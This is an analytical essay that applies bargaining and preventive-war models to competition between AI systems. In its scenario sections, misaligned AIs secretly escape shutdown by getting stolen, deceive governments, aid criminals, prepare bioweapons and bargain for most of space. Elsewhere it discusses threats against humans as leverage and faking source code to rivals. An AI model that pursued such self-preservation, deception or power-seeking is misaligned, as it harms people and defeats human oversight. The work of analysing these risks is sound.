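Suppose the stronger of two sides has a 90% chance of winning a war that would leave 60 of the 100 units. It expects 54 units from fighting, and the weaker side expects 6. If they agree to merge and split the 40 units saved by peace equally, they get 74 and 26. Now suppose the weaker side builds a weapon that would kill many people without making victory any more likely. If the stronger side cares about those deaths as much as it would care about losing 50 units, war is worth only 4 to it. Avoiding war then saves the equivalent of 90 units. Splitting that equally gives each side its war payoff plus 45, so the stronger side ends up with 49 and the weaker side with 51.

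Under this rule, each unit of harm that only one side minds shifts half a unit of value from that side to the other. If both sides minded the deaths equally, the weapon would change nothing. A misaligned system that is indifferent to human deaths could gain by threatening to kill people, but an aligned system could not gain by making the same threat in return.

The weaker side's threat works only if the stronger side believes that failure to agree would lead to war. A weaker side that expects 6 units from fighting would do better to accept an offer of 10. If the stronger side is sure that its rival would accept, it can offer 10 and refuse to offer more. The outcome depends largely on whether the weaker side can convince others that it would rather fight than take a bad deal.

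Weapons, especially software for cyberattacks or small amounts of a dangerous germ, are easier to hide than data centres. But a side has to reveal a weapon before it can improve the terms of a deal, and the stronger side might then find a defence. Spending on weapons is wasted even if peace holds, and stockpiles add a risk of accidents and of war by mistake.

### Allies and infrastructure

An AI system can also gain power by winning over governments or controlling the armies, power grids and communication networks that governments depend on. Like chips taken from a rival, these assets strengthen the side that gains them and weaken the other.

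Competing for an ally wastes little if the two sides just make rival offers, since the ally keeps whatever it is given. Gaining influence by spreading lies or making countries fear each other does real damage. Everyone can see a public alliance, but it is much harder to tell how far a government relies on an AI system's advice, or whether the system has hidden access to the government's computers. Allies also have their own goals. A government may demand part of its AI partner's share, or switch the system off when it stops being useful.

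### A scenario in which the weaker side gets more

In the AI Futures Project's story of Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2, two sides collect very different assets before they divide the universe. The story is fiction, but its author chose what seemed most likely to happen at each step. Colleagues helped with those choices and thought the events at least plausible.

The story begins in 2027 with three American companies about a month apart in the race to build advanced AI. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind. One of the American companies, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and secretly misaligned. Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may shut it down, so it lets Chinese spies steal a copy. At DeepCent, the copy allies with another misaligned system, Deep-1. The two form something like a merged company, with hundreds of thousands of copies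 working together. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can. Deep-1 improves so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

Meanwhile, the American side collects compute. Elaris Labs, which built the aligned system Elara-3, absorbs a rival, whose shareholders get 40% of the combined business. Tests then suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The government uses emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

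Agent-4 survives outside American control but has lost most of its hardware, so it looks for allies. It offers its services to dozens of governments and tells them that the United States wants to dominate them. Washington threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4 and offers to share 15% of American AI compute with countries that let its inspectors into their data centres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4. Agent-4 also secretly helps criminal groups, because frightened governments are more willing to give it control of their defences. By the end of November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to a large part of several countries' military technology and are preparing biological weapons.

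Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. They could wait and collect more resources, but Elara-3 would improve faster because it has more compute. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force but does not escalate further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably cannot start a war big enough to give them an opening, so they contact Elara-3 to propose a deal.

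The two misaligned systems, Agent-4 and Deep-2, care little about Earth and leave it to Elara-3. Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%. Elara-3 holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies, and a jointly built AI enforces the division. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole plan. The other two tell the governments that support them only about a public arms control treaty. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have betrayed them. Countries then join a world government led by the United States.

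Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably have lost a war, but they get three quarters of space, partly because only Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill. Suppose that Elara-3's side has a 90% chance of winning and the two sides use the bargaining rule from the weapons example. That side's share falls to 25% only if the deaths matter to Elara-3 as much as losing 98 of the 100 units.

The misaligned pair also have an advantage because they are more willing to gamble. If humans think that a quarter of space is 95% as good as all of it, they will prefer a guaranteed quarter to a 90% chance of everything, even if the war would kill nobody. That view may be reasonable, since a quarter is far more than humans could use for a very long time. Agent-4 and Deep-2 find a gamble on all of space more attractive because they value each additional galaxy much more and expect to become irrelevant if they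 do nothing.

These reasons explain why Elara-3 might accept 25%, but not why it couldn't get more. If a 10% chance of everything is worth about a tenth of space to the misaligned pair, they should prefer any larger guaranteed share to a war, so Elara-3 could have offered them a fifth. The pair were also running out of time, which usually weakens a bargaining position. The story's author thinks it is plausible that the deal would collapse and lead to a world war, finds it hard to predict which outcome is more likely, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out.

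### The deal in *AI 2027*

The jointly built enforcer comes from an earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In one of its endings, the American system Agent-5 makes a deal with DeepCent's AI, and they build a successor with a mixture of both systems' goals. This is a full merger, whereas Elara-3 and its rivals keep separate goals and divide territory. Agent-5 also serves its misaligned predecessor, Agent-4, so unlike Elara-3, it does not bargain on behalf of humans.

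The two systems are very unequal. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that China would have about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 10%. They also put DeepCent about six months behind the best American models.

The critic Gatlen accepts that both systems might want a deal, and guesses there is a 70% chance that DeepCent's AI has enough influence to make an agreement better than conflict, if bargaining had no drawbacks. DeepCent's AI could persuade China to threaten American companies or bomb their data centres, or convince the world to shut both systems down. Gatlen's doubts are mostly about carrying the deal out. If Agent-5 is much more intelligent, DeepCent's AI may be unable to tell whether their successor will serve both of them, and might demand more than Agent-5 is willing to give to make up for the risk. Combining two sets of goals could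 also take so long that humans notice, or that another developer builds something more powerful.

As an alternative, Gatlen suggests a lottery in which one system is deleted. Suppose a fight would leave Agent-5 in control 40% of the time and DeepCent's AI in control 10% of the time, and would destroy both in the remaining 50%. The systems could agree to a lottery with a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5 and an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent's AI. Each would then be twice as likely to end up in control as in a fight, and they would not have to combine their goals. But they would still need to make sure that the loser had been deleted and that neither attacked before the draw, and no third party would be strong enough to guarantee either.

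These doubts apply less to the deal with Elara-3, because the systems in that story are closer in ability and do not have to combine their goals. They still have to trust the AI they build together, and even after it is running they are not completely sure it will honour their agreement. If such deals are as hard to carry out as Gatlen thinks, a weaker system would have even more reason to prefer weapons and allies it controls itself, since it might need them if the deal failed.

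## How early gains compound and can provoke an attack

The arming models above cover a single round, but a side that gets more chips and factories this year can use them to get still more next year. Its rival may then want to attack while it still has a good chance of winning, so two sides that expected to merge could end up in a war neither wanted.

### Land that helps to win more land

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory. In each period the first state announces a division of the land, and the second either accepts it or goes to war, which damages both states and eliminates the loser. The odds in that war depend on how much land each state held in the previous period, because the first state has not yet had time to turn its new land into military strength. If the second state accepts, the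 first has time to do this and starts the next period stronger.

Suppose all the land together yields 1 unit per period, and each state values a unit in the next period at 0.9 units now (a discount factor of 0.9). Holding all the land forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 units. Each state loses 0.5 units by fighting a war, whoever wins, and its chance of winning equals its share of the land.

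If the states start with half the land each, the first can demand another 0.5% of the total. The second accepts, because it would lose more by fighting than by giving up the land and the bargaining power that comes with it. The first state can repeat this demand every period, and after 100 periods the second has lost all its land without a war.

The second state resists more when land affects the odds of winning. If its odds stayed at 50% no matter how much land it lost, the first state could take 5% of the land at once but would then have to stop. When land brings power, the first state needs ten periods to gain as much, but it can continue taking land after that.

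Peace lasts in this model because the first state can always find a demand too small to fight over. This requires that the states can divide land as finely as they like, that the odds of winning a war change smoothly as land changes hands, and that leaders do not enjoy risk for its own sake.

### Offence and defence dominance

Whether the second state's losses ever stop depends on how much a little land changes the odds. Starting from an even split, a small gain changes the odds a lot under offence dominance (decisiveness above 1 in the contest function used earlier) but only a little under defence dominance (decisiveness below 1).

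Suppose first that defence dominates, so that each percentage point of land adds only half a point to a state's chance of winning a war. From almost any starting point, the division then moves towards 60% for the first state and 40% for the second. With 40% of the land, the second state would win a war 45% of the time. It expects 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 units from fighting and 4 from keeping what it has, so it will give up no more. If it started with only 20% of the land, it would have a 35% chance of winning and would rather fight than keep that share, so the first state would have to hand some land back.

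Now suppose offence dominates, and each point of land adds two points to a state's odds of winning. From an even split, the second state loses land slowly at first, then faster, and disappears after about 35 periods. The first state has an advantage because it makes all the offers, but it would be the one to shrink if it started with less than 45% of the land. Fearon shows that the contrast between offence and defence dominance holds under many other bargaining procedures, as long as either side can choose to fight in any period and land keeps moving in one direction.

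If defending were easier than attacking, a weaker AI system could safely give up some chips to its rival, because the rival's demands would eventually stop. If attacking were easier, each concession would make the next demand harder to refuse.

### When a small gain makes the odds jump

Small concessions cannot keep the peace if one of them would suddenly change who would win a war. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river. Each can defend itself while it controls its own bank, but a state that crosses the river can quickly conquer the other.

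Suppose each state has half the land, and the first would win a war 60% of the time. The first expects 5.5 units from fighting and only 5 from keeping its half, so it wants more land. The second expects 3.5 units from a war but at most half a unit from accepting the demand, because giving up any land on its own bank would leave it helpless in the next period. It therefore fights. Both states would prefer a permanent division of 60 to 40, worth 6 units to the first and 4 to the second, but the first cannot credibly promise to stop at 60% of the land.

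The same problem arises when the sides can only transfer something valuable in one piece. A chip factory is hard to divide, and so are a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In Fearon's model, patient states that can only trade land in indivisible pieces fight when they are moderately unequal in strength, but stay at peace when they are roughly equal or when one is too weak to have any hope of winning.

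In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein finds similar obstacles to a bargain between AI systems and humans. If humans let an AI system improve itself a little, it becomes a little more powerful and can ask for more. If the system accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker and may have to accept worse terms later. Two AI systems negotiating over limits on each other's research would have the same difficulty.

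### Powell's condition for preventive war

In Fearon's model, power shifts only when the states agree to transfer land, so they can slow the shift by transferring less. AI systems may not have that option, because a rival's research can continue inside its own data centres whatever the two sides agree about other matters.

The political scientist Robert Powell worked out when a shift of this kind leads to preventive war, in which a declining side attacks before it becomes weaker. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, apply his condition to trade disputes. The rising side makes an offer in each period, and the declining side accepts or fights. The declining side attacks if

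p1/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ × (p2/(1 − δ) − c)

where p1 is its chance of winning now, p2 is its chance from the next period onwards, δ is the discount factor and c is what a war would cost it. The left side of the formula is the value of fighting now. The right side is the best peaceful offer, in which the declining side gets the whole prize for one period and then whatever its weaker position can secure.

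Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1 unit per period, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the declining side would lose 0.5 units by fighting. If its odds of winning will fall from 60% to 40%, fighting now is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 units to it. From the next period, the rising side needs to offer only what a war would be worth by then, which is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 units, or 3.15 today. Even with this period's whole prize added, the best peaceful offer is worth 4.15, so the declining side attacks. If its odds will fall only to 58%, the best peaceful offer is worth 5.77, and it does not attack.

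In the first case, the rising side would like to avoid war through concessions, but it would have to hand over 2.35 units in the first period, when the whole prize is only 1. In the second case, 0.73 units would be enough. Even in the first case, the two sides could avoid war with a permanent 58–42 split, which both prefer to fighting, if the rising side could bind itself to keep it.

With these numbers, the declining side attacks if it expects its odds to drop below 55%. But the speed of the shift matters more than its total size, since the same fall from 60% to 40% can happen peacefully if it takes ten periods instead of one. The rising side then gives up 73% of the prize in the first period and gradually less after that.

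| Declining side's odds now | Odds next period | Value of fighting now | Best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 5.5 | 5.77 | Peace |
| 60% | 40% | 5.5 | 4.15 | Attack |
| 90% | 88% | 8.5 | 8.47 | Attack |
| 39% | 20% | 3.4 | 2.35 | Attack |
| 12% | 2% | 0.7 | 1 | Surrender |

A strong side will attack over a smaller decline than a weak side will. A side with a 90% chance of winning expects nearly all of the current prize, so its rival has little left to offer as compensation.

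Patience also makes an attack more likely. If the declining side valued a unit next year at 0.99 of a unit now, and would still lose 5% of the value of everything in a war, it would attack over a fall from 60% to 59.5%. An AI system whose goals concerned the distant future might be at least that patient.

Making war more damaging deters an attack less than one might expect. If war did 2 units of damage to the declining side instead of 0.5, that side would still attack over a fall of about 7 points instead of 5. The greater damage makes fighting less attractive now, but it also lets the rising side offer less later. The damage would have to reach 5 units, half the value of the prize, before a side with 60% odds would never attack.

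An expected merger makes the declining side somewhat less likely to attack. Suppose both sides are certain that they will merge in the next period and permanently split everything in proportion to their odds at that time. The declining side would then tolerate a fall in its odds to 50%, rather than only to 55%, because its rival could no longer use the threat of war to push its share below its odds. It would still attack if it expected a fall to 40%, since waiting for the merger would be worth only 4.6 units.

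### How compute feeds back into power

Chips used for AI research can lead to discoveries that make the same chips more productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress in this loop: AI systems can become capable of more research tasks, and they can produce more research per unit of compute on the tasks they already do. The second works like population growth among the automated researchers. If the loop sustained itself with no extra compute or human researchers, it would cause a software-driven intelligence explosion.

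Even without such an explosion, unequal growth could meet Powell's condition. Suppose one side has 60 chips and the other has 40, and each side's odds of winning equal its share of the chips. The first side doubles its chips in a year, while the second doubles its chips every nine months, about the worldwide rate given earlier. After a year, the first side has 120 chips and the second has about 101, so the first side's odds have fallen from 60% to 54%. If each period lasts a year, that drop is enough to make the first side attack.

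Countries have not gone to war over changes of this size, probably because compute has had much less influence on who would win a war than the example assumes.

Accelerating growth also makes a head start of a given length worth more. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that if growth keeps speeding up, a country with an early economic lead would pull further ahead without attacking anyone. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a small lead could widen quickly once one group automates AI research.

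Suppose two sides follow the same path, with one six months behind. While capability doubles every nine months, the leader is always about 1.6 times as capable. If decisiveness is 1, the trailing side's chance of winning stays at 39%. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same six-month gap makes the leader four times as capable, and the trailing side's chance falls to 20%. At a doubling time of one month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and the trailing side's chance is less than 2%.

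If faster research caused the fall from 39% to 20% within a year, the side that was behind would attack. If the same fall were spread evenly over three years, that side could accept a peaceful offer instead, but the leader would have to give it about 90% of the prize in the first year. Few leaders would like that bargain, although in this model it is still better for them than a war.

### Whether the feedback is fast enough

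*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the research and finds that the productivity gains from automated AI research are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching the level needed. The limited data suggest that diminishing returns would not prevent one.

The evidence on compute is less clear. If the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the data suggest that software progress alone could not cause an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how several other shortages could slow the loop. A million automated researchers might achieve little if they had to wait for a few human experts, or for chips to test their ideas on. Such shortages would make a sudden shift in power less likely, but they would also increase the incentive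 to grab each additional chip.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop. Growth can reach a mathematical singularity, where capability becomes infinite on a definite date, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, growth can be faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity.

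Growth far short of a singularity can provoke a preventive war. In the example above, capability multiplies by about 1.6 every six months at first, and later by four. A loop with a fixed generation time of six months could produce both rates, but it would at least give a rival six months between improvements to catch up or negotiate.

A lagging side might catch up by copying the leader. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant thinks that stopping technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they would not become 100 times faster just because a country's research did. Theft of a complete AI model is an exception, since the thief can gain years of work at once. Such a theft could also suddenly shift the odds and make the leader the declining side.

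### Nuclear weapons and the link to military odds

Research progress can provoke an attack only if it also changes who would win a war, and Fearon doubts that it would do so suddenly. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines broadly as computers that match or exceed human abilities. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. For the same reason, a country with AGI would struggle to conquer a nuclear-armed rival unless it could destroy all the rival's weapons at once or stop every one from reaching its target.

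Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles all at once, with no chance to test the plan in real conditions. The defender could add decoys or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would require new factories and thousands of decisions about how an army should use it, so power would shift more slowly. He also guesses that AGI would favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross ground.

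If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI would have less to fear from waiting, and it would suffer heavy losses if it attacked a nuclear-armed leader. Both would make preventive war less likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which built superintelligence alone would become so powerful that no one could punish it for breaking its earlier promises. Economic growth, new weapons or a way to disable nuclear arsenals could each give it that power.

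Fearon's case is stronger for countries than for independent AI systems, and he says he has no considered view on the latter. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening cities that leaders want to protect. A misaligned system might not care about cities, though it would still care about the data centres and power stations that keep it running. It could also win over the people who control the weapons, and Fearon admits he has no good answer to that if AI becomes good enough at manipulation.

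In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead to an attack even if no such strike is possible. Import AI (2025) describes the resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, they may also give those leaders a reason to attack.

### Build-up, attack or surrender

If power shifts slowly, or defence has the advantage over attack, the most likely result is a peaceful build-up that uses a lot of resources. Both sides keep arming to protect their shares, much as in the one-round model, and the declining side gets enough compensation to keep it from attacking. Treaties that limit what each side may acquire could reduce the resources spent on the build-up.

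A rising side may also hold itself back. In Liu and Wen, a rising country can keep trade barriers that make the disputed market less valuable, so an attacker has less to win. Suppose a barrier cuts the prize from 1 unit per period to 0.7. The rising side removes it once the shift in power is over, but a war would make it permanent. When the declining side's odds of winning are about to fall from 60% to 40%, war is worth 3.7 units to it and the best peaceful offer is worth 3.85, so it no longer attacks. If the rising side's war cost is also 0.5, it expects 6 units from this arrangement, compared with 3.5 from a war. An AI system might achieve something similar by building chips that stop working if a rival seizes them.

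If power shifts quickly and the declining side still has a good chance of winning, a preventive attack becomes more likely. The attack might be much smaller than a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. In a model by Schram, which Liu and Wen describe, such low-level conflict can prevent a larger war by slowing the rising side. But the target may retaliate, or mistake the sabotage for the start of a larger attack.

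The declining side could also be the leader. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, although the probability of war is low in either case. The figures in the table are consistent with this, since a side with 90% odds attacks over a two-point decline.

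A side that is already very weak may surrender instead. With a 12% chance of winning, it expects 0.7 units from war, so it would accept 0.7 units now and nothing afterwards. Fearon notes that real countries sometimes fight in hopeless positions, as Finland did against the Soviet Union in 1939, perhaps because they hope for outside help or want a reputation for resisting. A weak but patient enough AI system would fight too, because it would value a small chance of gains lasting far into the future more than one good year.

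## Whether AI systems would merge at once and skip the race

In the models so far, both sides have time to arm before they settle. Two capable AI systems might instead foresee the whole race, including what they would lose in it, and merge before it began. This objection is hard to dismiss because it is consistent with power setting the weights. The only disagreement is over whether a side must actually build its weapons, or whether being able to build them is enough to earn it more weight.

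### The case for skipping the race

In an online discussion in 2017, one participant asked why an aligned AI should merge with a paperclip-making AI that it could simply switch off. Another replied that it should switch the paperclip maker off if doing so used no resources, but that if a war would destroy resources worth X, both AIs would do better to merge and use X/2 to make paperclips. The first participant objected that this rule rewards the paperclip maker for making itself harder to remove, so it would build defences or weapons and start an arms race.

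Suppose the aligned AI has 100 units of resources and would certainly win a war, but winning would destroy 20 of them. Under the rule, the paperclip maker gets 10 units. If it first spent 12 units on fortifications that raised the damage from a war to 60, it would get 30 units and net 18.

The other participant answered that the paperclip maker would not need to build any fortifications. Both AIs could predict the race's result and take it into account when they set the weights. In the example, the race would leave the aligned AI with 70 units and the paperclip maker with a net gain of 18. Any immediate merger that gives the paperclip maker between 18 and 30 units is at least as good for both as the race. If it gets 24, each AI is 6 units better off than after the race.

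The same reasoning applies to two equal sides. The one-round race described earlier leaves each with 25 of the 100 units, so both should welcome an immediate merger that gives each 50.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an arms race could improve each AI's bargaining position even if neither plans a war, as it does for countries. Even two benevolent AIs might arm if one suspected the other of lying about its goals. They allow, however, that the two could merge if they recognised each other's goals as compatible.

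The two views differ mainly in their assumptions about the start of bargaining. To skip the race entirely, the systems must be in contact and know how to merge before either begins to arm. They must also be able to make a binding deal and agree closely enough on how the race would have gone.

### Arming before contact

An AI system can't merge with a rival it hasn't met, but it can build chips and weapons in the meantime. If the two merge as soon as they meet, with weights set by their odds at that moment, the meeting becomes the deadline for arming. Each side then has the same incentive as in the one-round model and arms to 25 units before contact.

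A system that is unsure whether a rival exists has less reason to arm, but it still has some. If each of two systems thinks there is a 50% chance that it will meet the other, an extra unit of arms is worth half as much to it, so each acquires 12.5 units. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that even the only superintelligent AI on Earth might prepare for a rival that appears later, or for an alien AI.

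The period before contact could be short. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random time within one year, the first two successes would come about eight hours apart. They add that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence, so the real gap could be much longer.

An early lead also counts for less if the other side has time to catch up. Suppose side 1 arrives with 10 units of arms and side 2 with none, and that without a deal both would arm to 25 before dividing the 100 units equally. From that point on, side 1 would spend 15 more units and net 35, while side 2 would spend 25 and net 25. If they merge immediately, they save the 40 units they would have spent. If they split the saving equally, side 1 gets 55 and side 2 gets 45.

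Side 1's 10 units of early arms have therefore gained it only 5 units. That gain would not justify building weapons, though it could justify buying chips that had already earned back more than half their price. But if side 1 could win a war before side 2 caught up, its lead would count in full. Whether grabbing resources before contact is worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly a late starter could catch up.

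### Before merging is possible

Even if AI systems are in contact, they may not yet be able to merge, and that ability will probably develop gradually. One suggestion for neural networks is to isolate the parts that encode each system's goals and train a successor on a weighted average of them. This would depend on the advances in interpretability mentioned earlier. An AI system could become good at winning contracts, designing chips or breaking into computers well before it could build a successor that a rival would trust.

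The race can continue until the systems are able to merge. If both sides expect that to take two years, they can't avoid the race by merging now, even if doing so would use fewer resources. They could instead sign a treaty against arming, but without a joint successor, each would have to monitor the other for those two years.

Developers may also deliberately prevent contact between AI systems by keeping them on isolated networks, giving them short memories and restricting the messages they can exchange. These measures make it harder for misaligned systems to conspire and limit what a system can acquire. However, if two developers' systems can't negotiate with each other, the developers may still race to buy chips for those systems.

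Human control creates a further delay for aligned systems. The forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that the ability to coordinate with other AIs is likely to be important for competitiveness, so a safety method that prevents a system from merging puts it at a disadvantage. If a system must ask its developers before making any commitment, two others might merge while it waits for an answer.

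Suppose three equal sides are competing for the 100 units. Each spends about 22 units on arms, for a total of about 67. If two of them merge at once and the third cannot join, the merged pair still races against the third. Each of these two sides spends 25, so the total falls only to 50.

### Binding promises

Even systems that could build a successor together might not be able to trust each other until the successor was running. Suppose country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over unless they rolled a 1. But if nothing binds A to the result, A can attack after losing the roll. B's chance of being taken over then rises from 90% to 99%, so B should refuse to roll.

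Paying B to surrender doesn't solve the problem either, because A could take back the payment once it was in charge. Each side therefore wants to keep enough arms to punish cheating until the transfer is complete. If they transfer their assets in a hundred small steps, cheating at any one step gains little, as long as no single step decides who would win a war. Such a merger can avoid most of the race, but it still requires some arms at the start.

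AI systems may have ways to make promises that countries lack. The AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Oesterheld studies programs that decide what to do by simulating one another.

A simple program of this kind could prevent an arms race. With a small probability, say 5%, it stays unarmed without simulating its rival. Otherwise it simulates the rival's decision about whether to arm against it and makes the same choice. Without the 5% chance, two such programs would simulate each other forever. When two copies of this program meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a copy that stays unarmed without simulating its rival, and every copy before it makes the same choice, so neither side arms.

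A program that always armed would gain little against the simulating program. If the only choices are again to spend 25 units on arms or nothing, it would face an unarmed rival only 5% of the time, netting 75 units, and would net 25 otherwise. That averages 27.5 units, compared with the 50 it would get by copying the simulating program.

This result depends on each side reading the code that will make the decision. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a side could show its rival fake source code. It could also show genuine code for one system and leave another in control of the weapons, or its developers could change the system after the inspection. Even if both sides were honest, it would be difficult to predict a large neural network's decision from its code. The result also requires the programs to meet before either has armed.

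A side may also have trouble holding its own members to an agreement. The 2017 discussion treated each AI as a single decision-maker, although one participant doubted that a superintelligence would have to be one. If the group deciding how much to arm on each side received all of that side's gains from arming but supplied only half the resources, it would arm more heavily. In the 100-unit example, the two sides would arm to 50 units each and use up the whole prize. Such a group might resist an immediate merger even if its side as a whole would benefit.

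### Weights based on projected strength

Merging at once, on terms set by each side's odds of winning a war today, may not satisfy both sides if they expect their relative strength to change. Suppose side 1 would win a war today 60% of the time, but side 2's technology is improving faster, so that in a year side 2 would win 70% of the time if they spent equally on arms. Suppose also that side 1 would not attack in the meantime, perhaps because the people who control it would not allow it.

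If the two sides wait and then split the 100 units by their odds at that point, each spends 21 units on arms. Side 2 gets 70 and nets 49, while side 1 gets 30 and nets 9. An immediate merger based on today's odds would give side 2 only 40 units, so it would rather wait, even though that means going through an arms race.

Weights based on the odds a year from now would work. Side 2 would get 70 units and side 1 would get 30, which is 21 more for each than if they had waited. Side 1 has to accept a smaller share than its current strength seems to justify, but 30 units now is better than a net 9 later. Side 1 would accept any share above 9 units, and side 2 would accept any share above 49.

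The rising side is in a weaker position if its rival might attack. If a war today would leave 60 of the 100 units, Side 1 could expect 36 from attacking now and 9 from waiting, so it would attack if the talks failed. Side 2 could then expect only 24 units without a deal and would accept 40 after all. The threat of a preventive war, discussed in the previous section, can therefore move the weights back towards today's odds. If both sides can bind themselves to an immediate merger, they can avoid the war.

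Nobody would know the future odds exactly, so the sides might want weights that change with later events. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* explains that two parties who dislike risk can both gain from a deal, similar to insurance, that transfers wealth between them depending on how their relative wealth changes.

If AI systems that expect to merge agree to adjust the division later, the deal can bring back the incentive to arm. If half of the division were fixed in advance and the other half depended on their actual odds a year later, two equal sides would each still spend 12.5 units on arms. To avoid this, the adjustment would have to depend on something neither side could influence, such as whether a particular scientific theory turned out to be true.

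### Agreeing on how the race would go

The two sides can reach a deal without identical forecasts. Suppose again that neither would attack before the race was over, and that with equal spending, side 2 thinks it would win 80% of the time, while side 1 thinks side 2 would win 60% of the time. If each assumes that its rival shares its forecast, side 2 expects to net 64 units from a race and side 1 expects to net 16. Side 2 would accept any share above 64, and side 1 would offer up to 84. These ranges overlap because both sides expect a race to waste resources.

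A larger disagreement about who would win leaves no room for a deal. If side 2 thinks it would win 90% of the time and side 1 thinks they are evenly matched, side 2 expects to net 81 units from the race and side 1 expects to net 25. These add up to 106, so no division of 100 units gives both what they expect, and both will race.

The sides might narrow such a disagreement by sharing information. In the 2017 discussion, the defender of immediate mergers imagined one AI with a secret advantage in war. The other could promise it a larger share if the advantage proved real, and the two could agree on how to check. They might also let a simulated war, or a real war confined to 1% of the universe, decide the weights.

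Critics replied that even revealing that an advantage exists would help the other side look for it. Checking the advantage safely might require a neutral inspector with control over everything both sides own, since otherwise the side that learned the secret could use it and abandon the deal. But an inspector with that much control would already be close to the merged system the talks were supposed to create. The defender conceded that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem that people know almost nothing about.

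A side that cannot safely prove a secret advantage won't get a larger share for it in an immediate merger. It may prefer to acquire assets that everyone can count, such as data centres, even if they would be less useful in a war. Or it may keep the advantage secret and refuse to merge until it has a chance to use it.

### Arming in secret

The argument for immediate mergers assumes that better negotiations save resources, but they don't always. As mentioned earlier, Meirowitz and colleagues found that peace talks can increase secret arming.

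In the model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each secretly chooses whether to arm, and then both make demands. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each side gets what it asked for plus half of what is left. Otherwise they fight. Suppose that arming costs 0.09, that a war reduces the value of the prize to 0.8, and that an armed side beats an unarmed one 80% of the time, while sides of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning.

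An armed side can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from fighting an unarmed one, so it demands 0.64, and an unarmed side demands 0.36. If only one side is armed, the demands add up to 1 and the two settle. Two unarmed sides also settle, splitting the remaining 0.28 so that each gets 0.5. Two armed sides fight, and each expects 0.4.

Without talks, each side arms with a probability of 0.5. An armed side then has an equal chance of getting 0.64 or 0.4, which averages 0.52. Arming uses up part of that, leaving 0.43. An unarmed side has an equal chance of getting 0.5 or 0.36, which also averages 0.43. Since neither choice is better, each side is willing to choose at random. The probability that both arm and go to war is 0.25.

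Suppose the sides can talk before making their demands and tell each other whether they are armed. They have a reason to be truthful, because an unarmed side that claimed to be armed could end up in a war it would probably lose. When both are armed, the talks sometimes lead them to split the prize equally instead of fighting. If each side still armed half the time, talks could prevent up to about 18% of the wars between armed sides, reducing the overall probability of war to about 0.21.

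But if talks made armed sides less likely to fight each other, more sides would arm. Before subtracting the 0.09 that arming uses up, a side gains 0.14 by arming if the two sides settle, whatever the other has done. A war between two armed sides reduces that gain by 0.1. Arming therefore breaks even only if an armed side has a 50% chance of ending up in a war. Below that chance, arming is worthwhile, so more sides arm until the chance is back to 50%.

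If talks prevent one in ten wars between armed sides, each side arms with a probability of about 0.56, and the overall probability of war rises to 0.28. If they prevent one in seven, these probabilities are about 0.58 and 0.29. The effect cannot go much further in this example, because an armed side would then be so likely to meet another armed side that it would rather accept an equal split than risk a fight.

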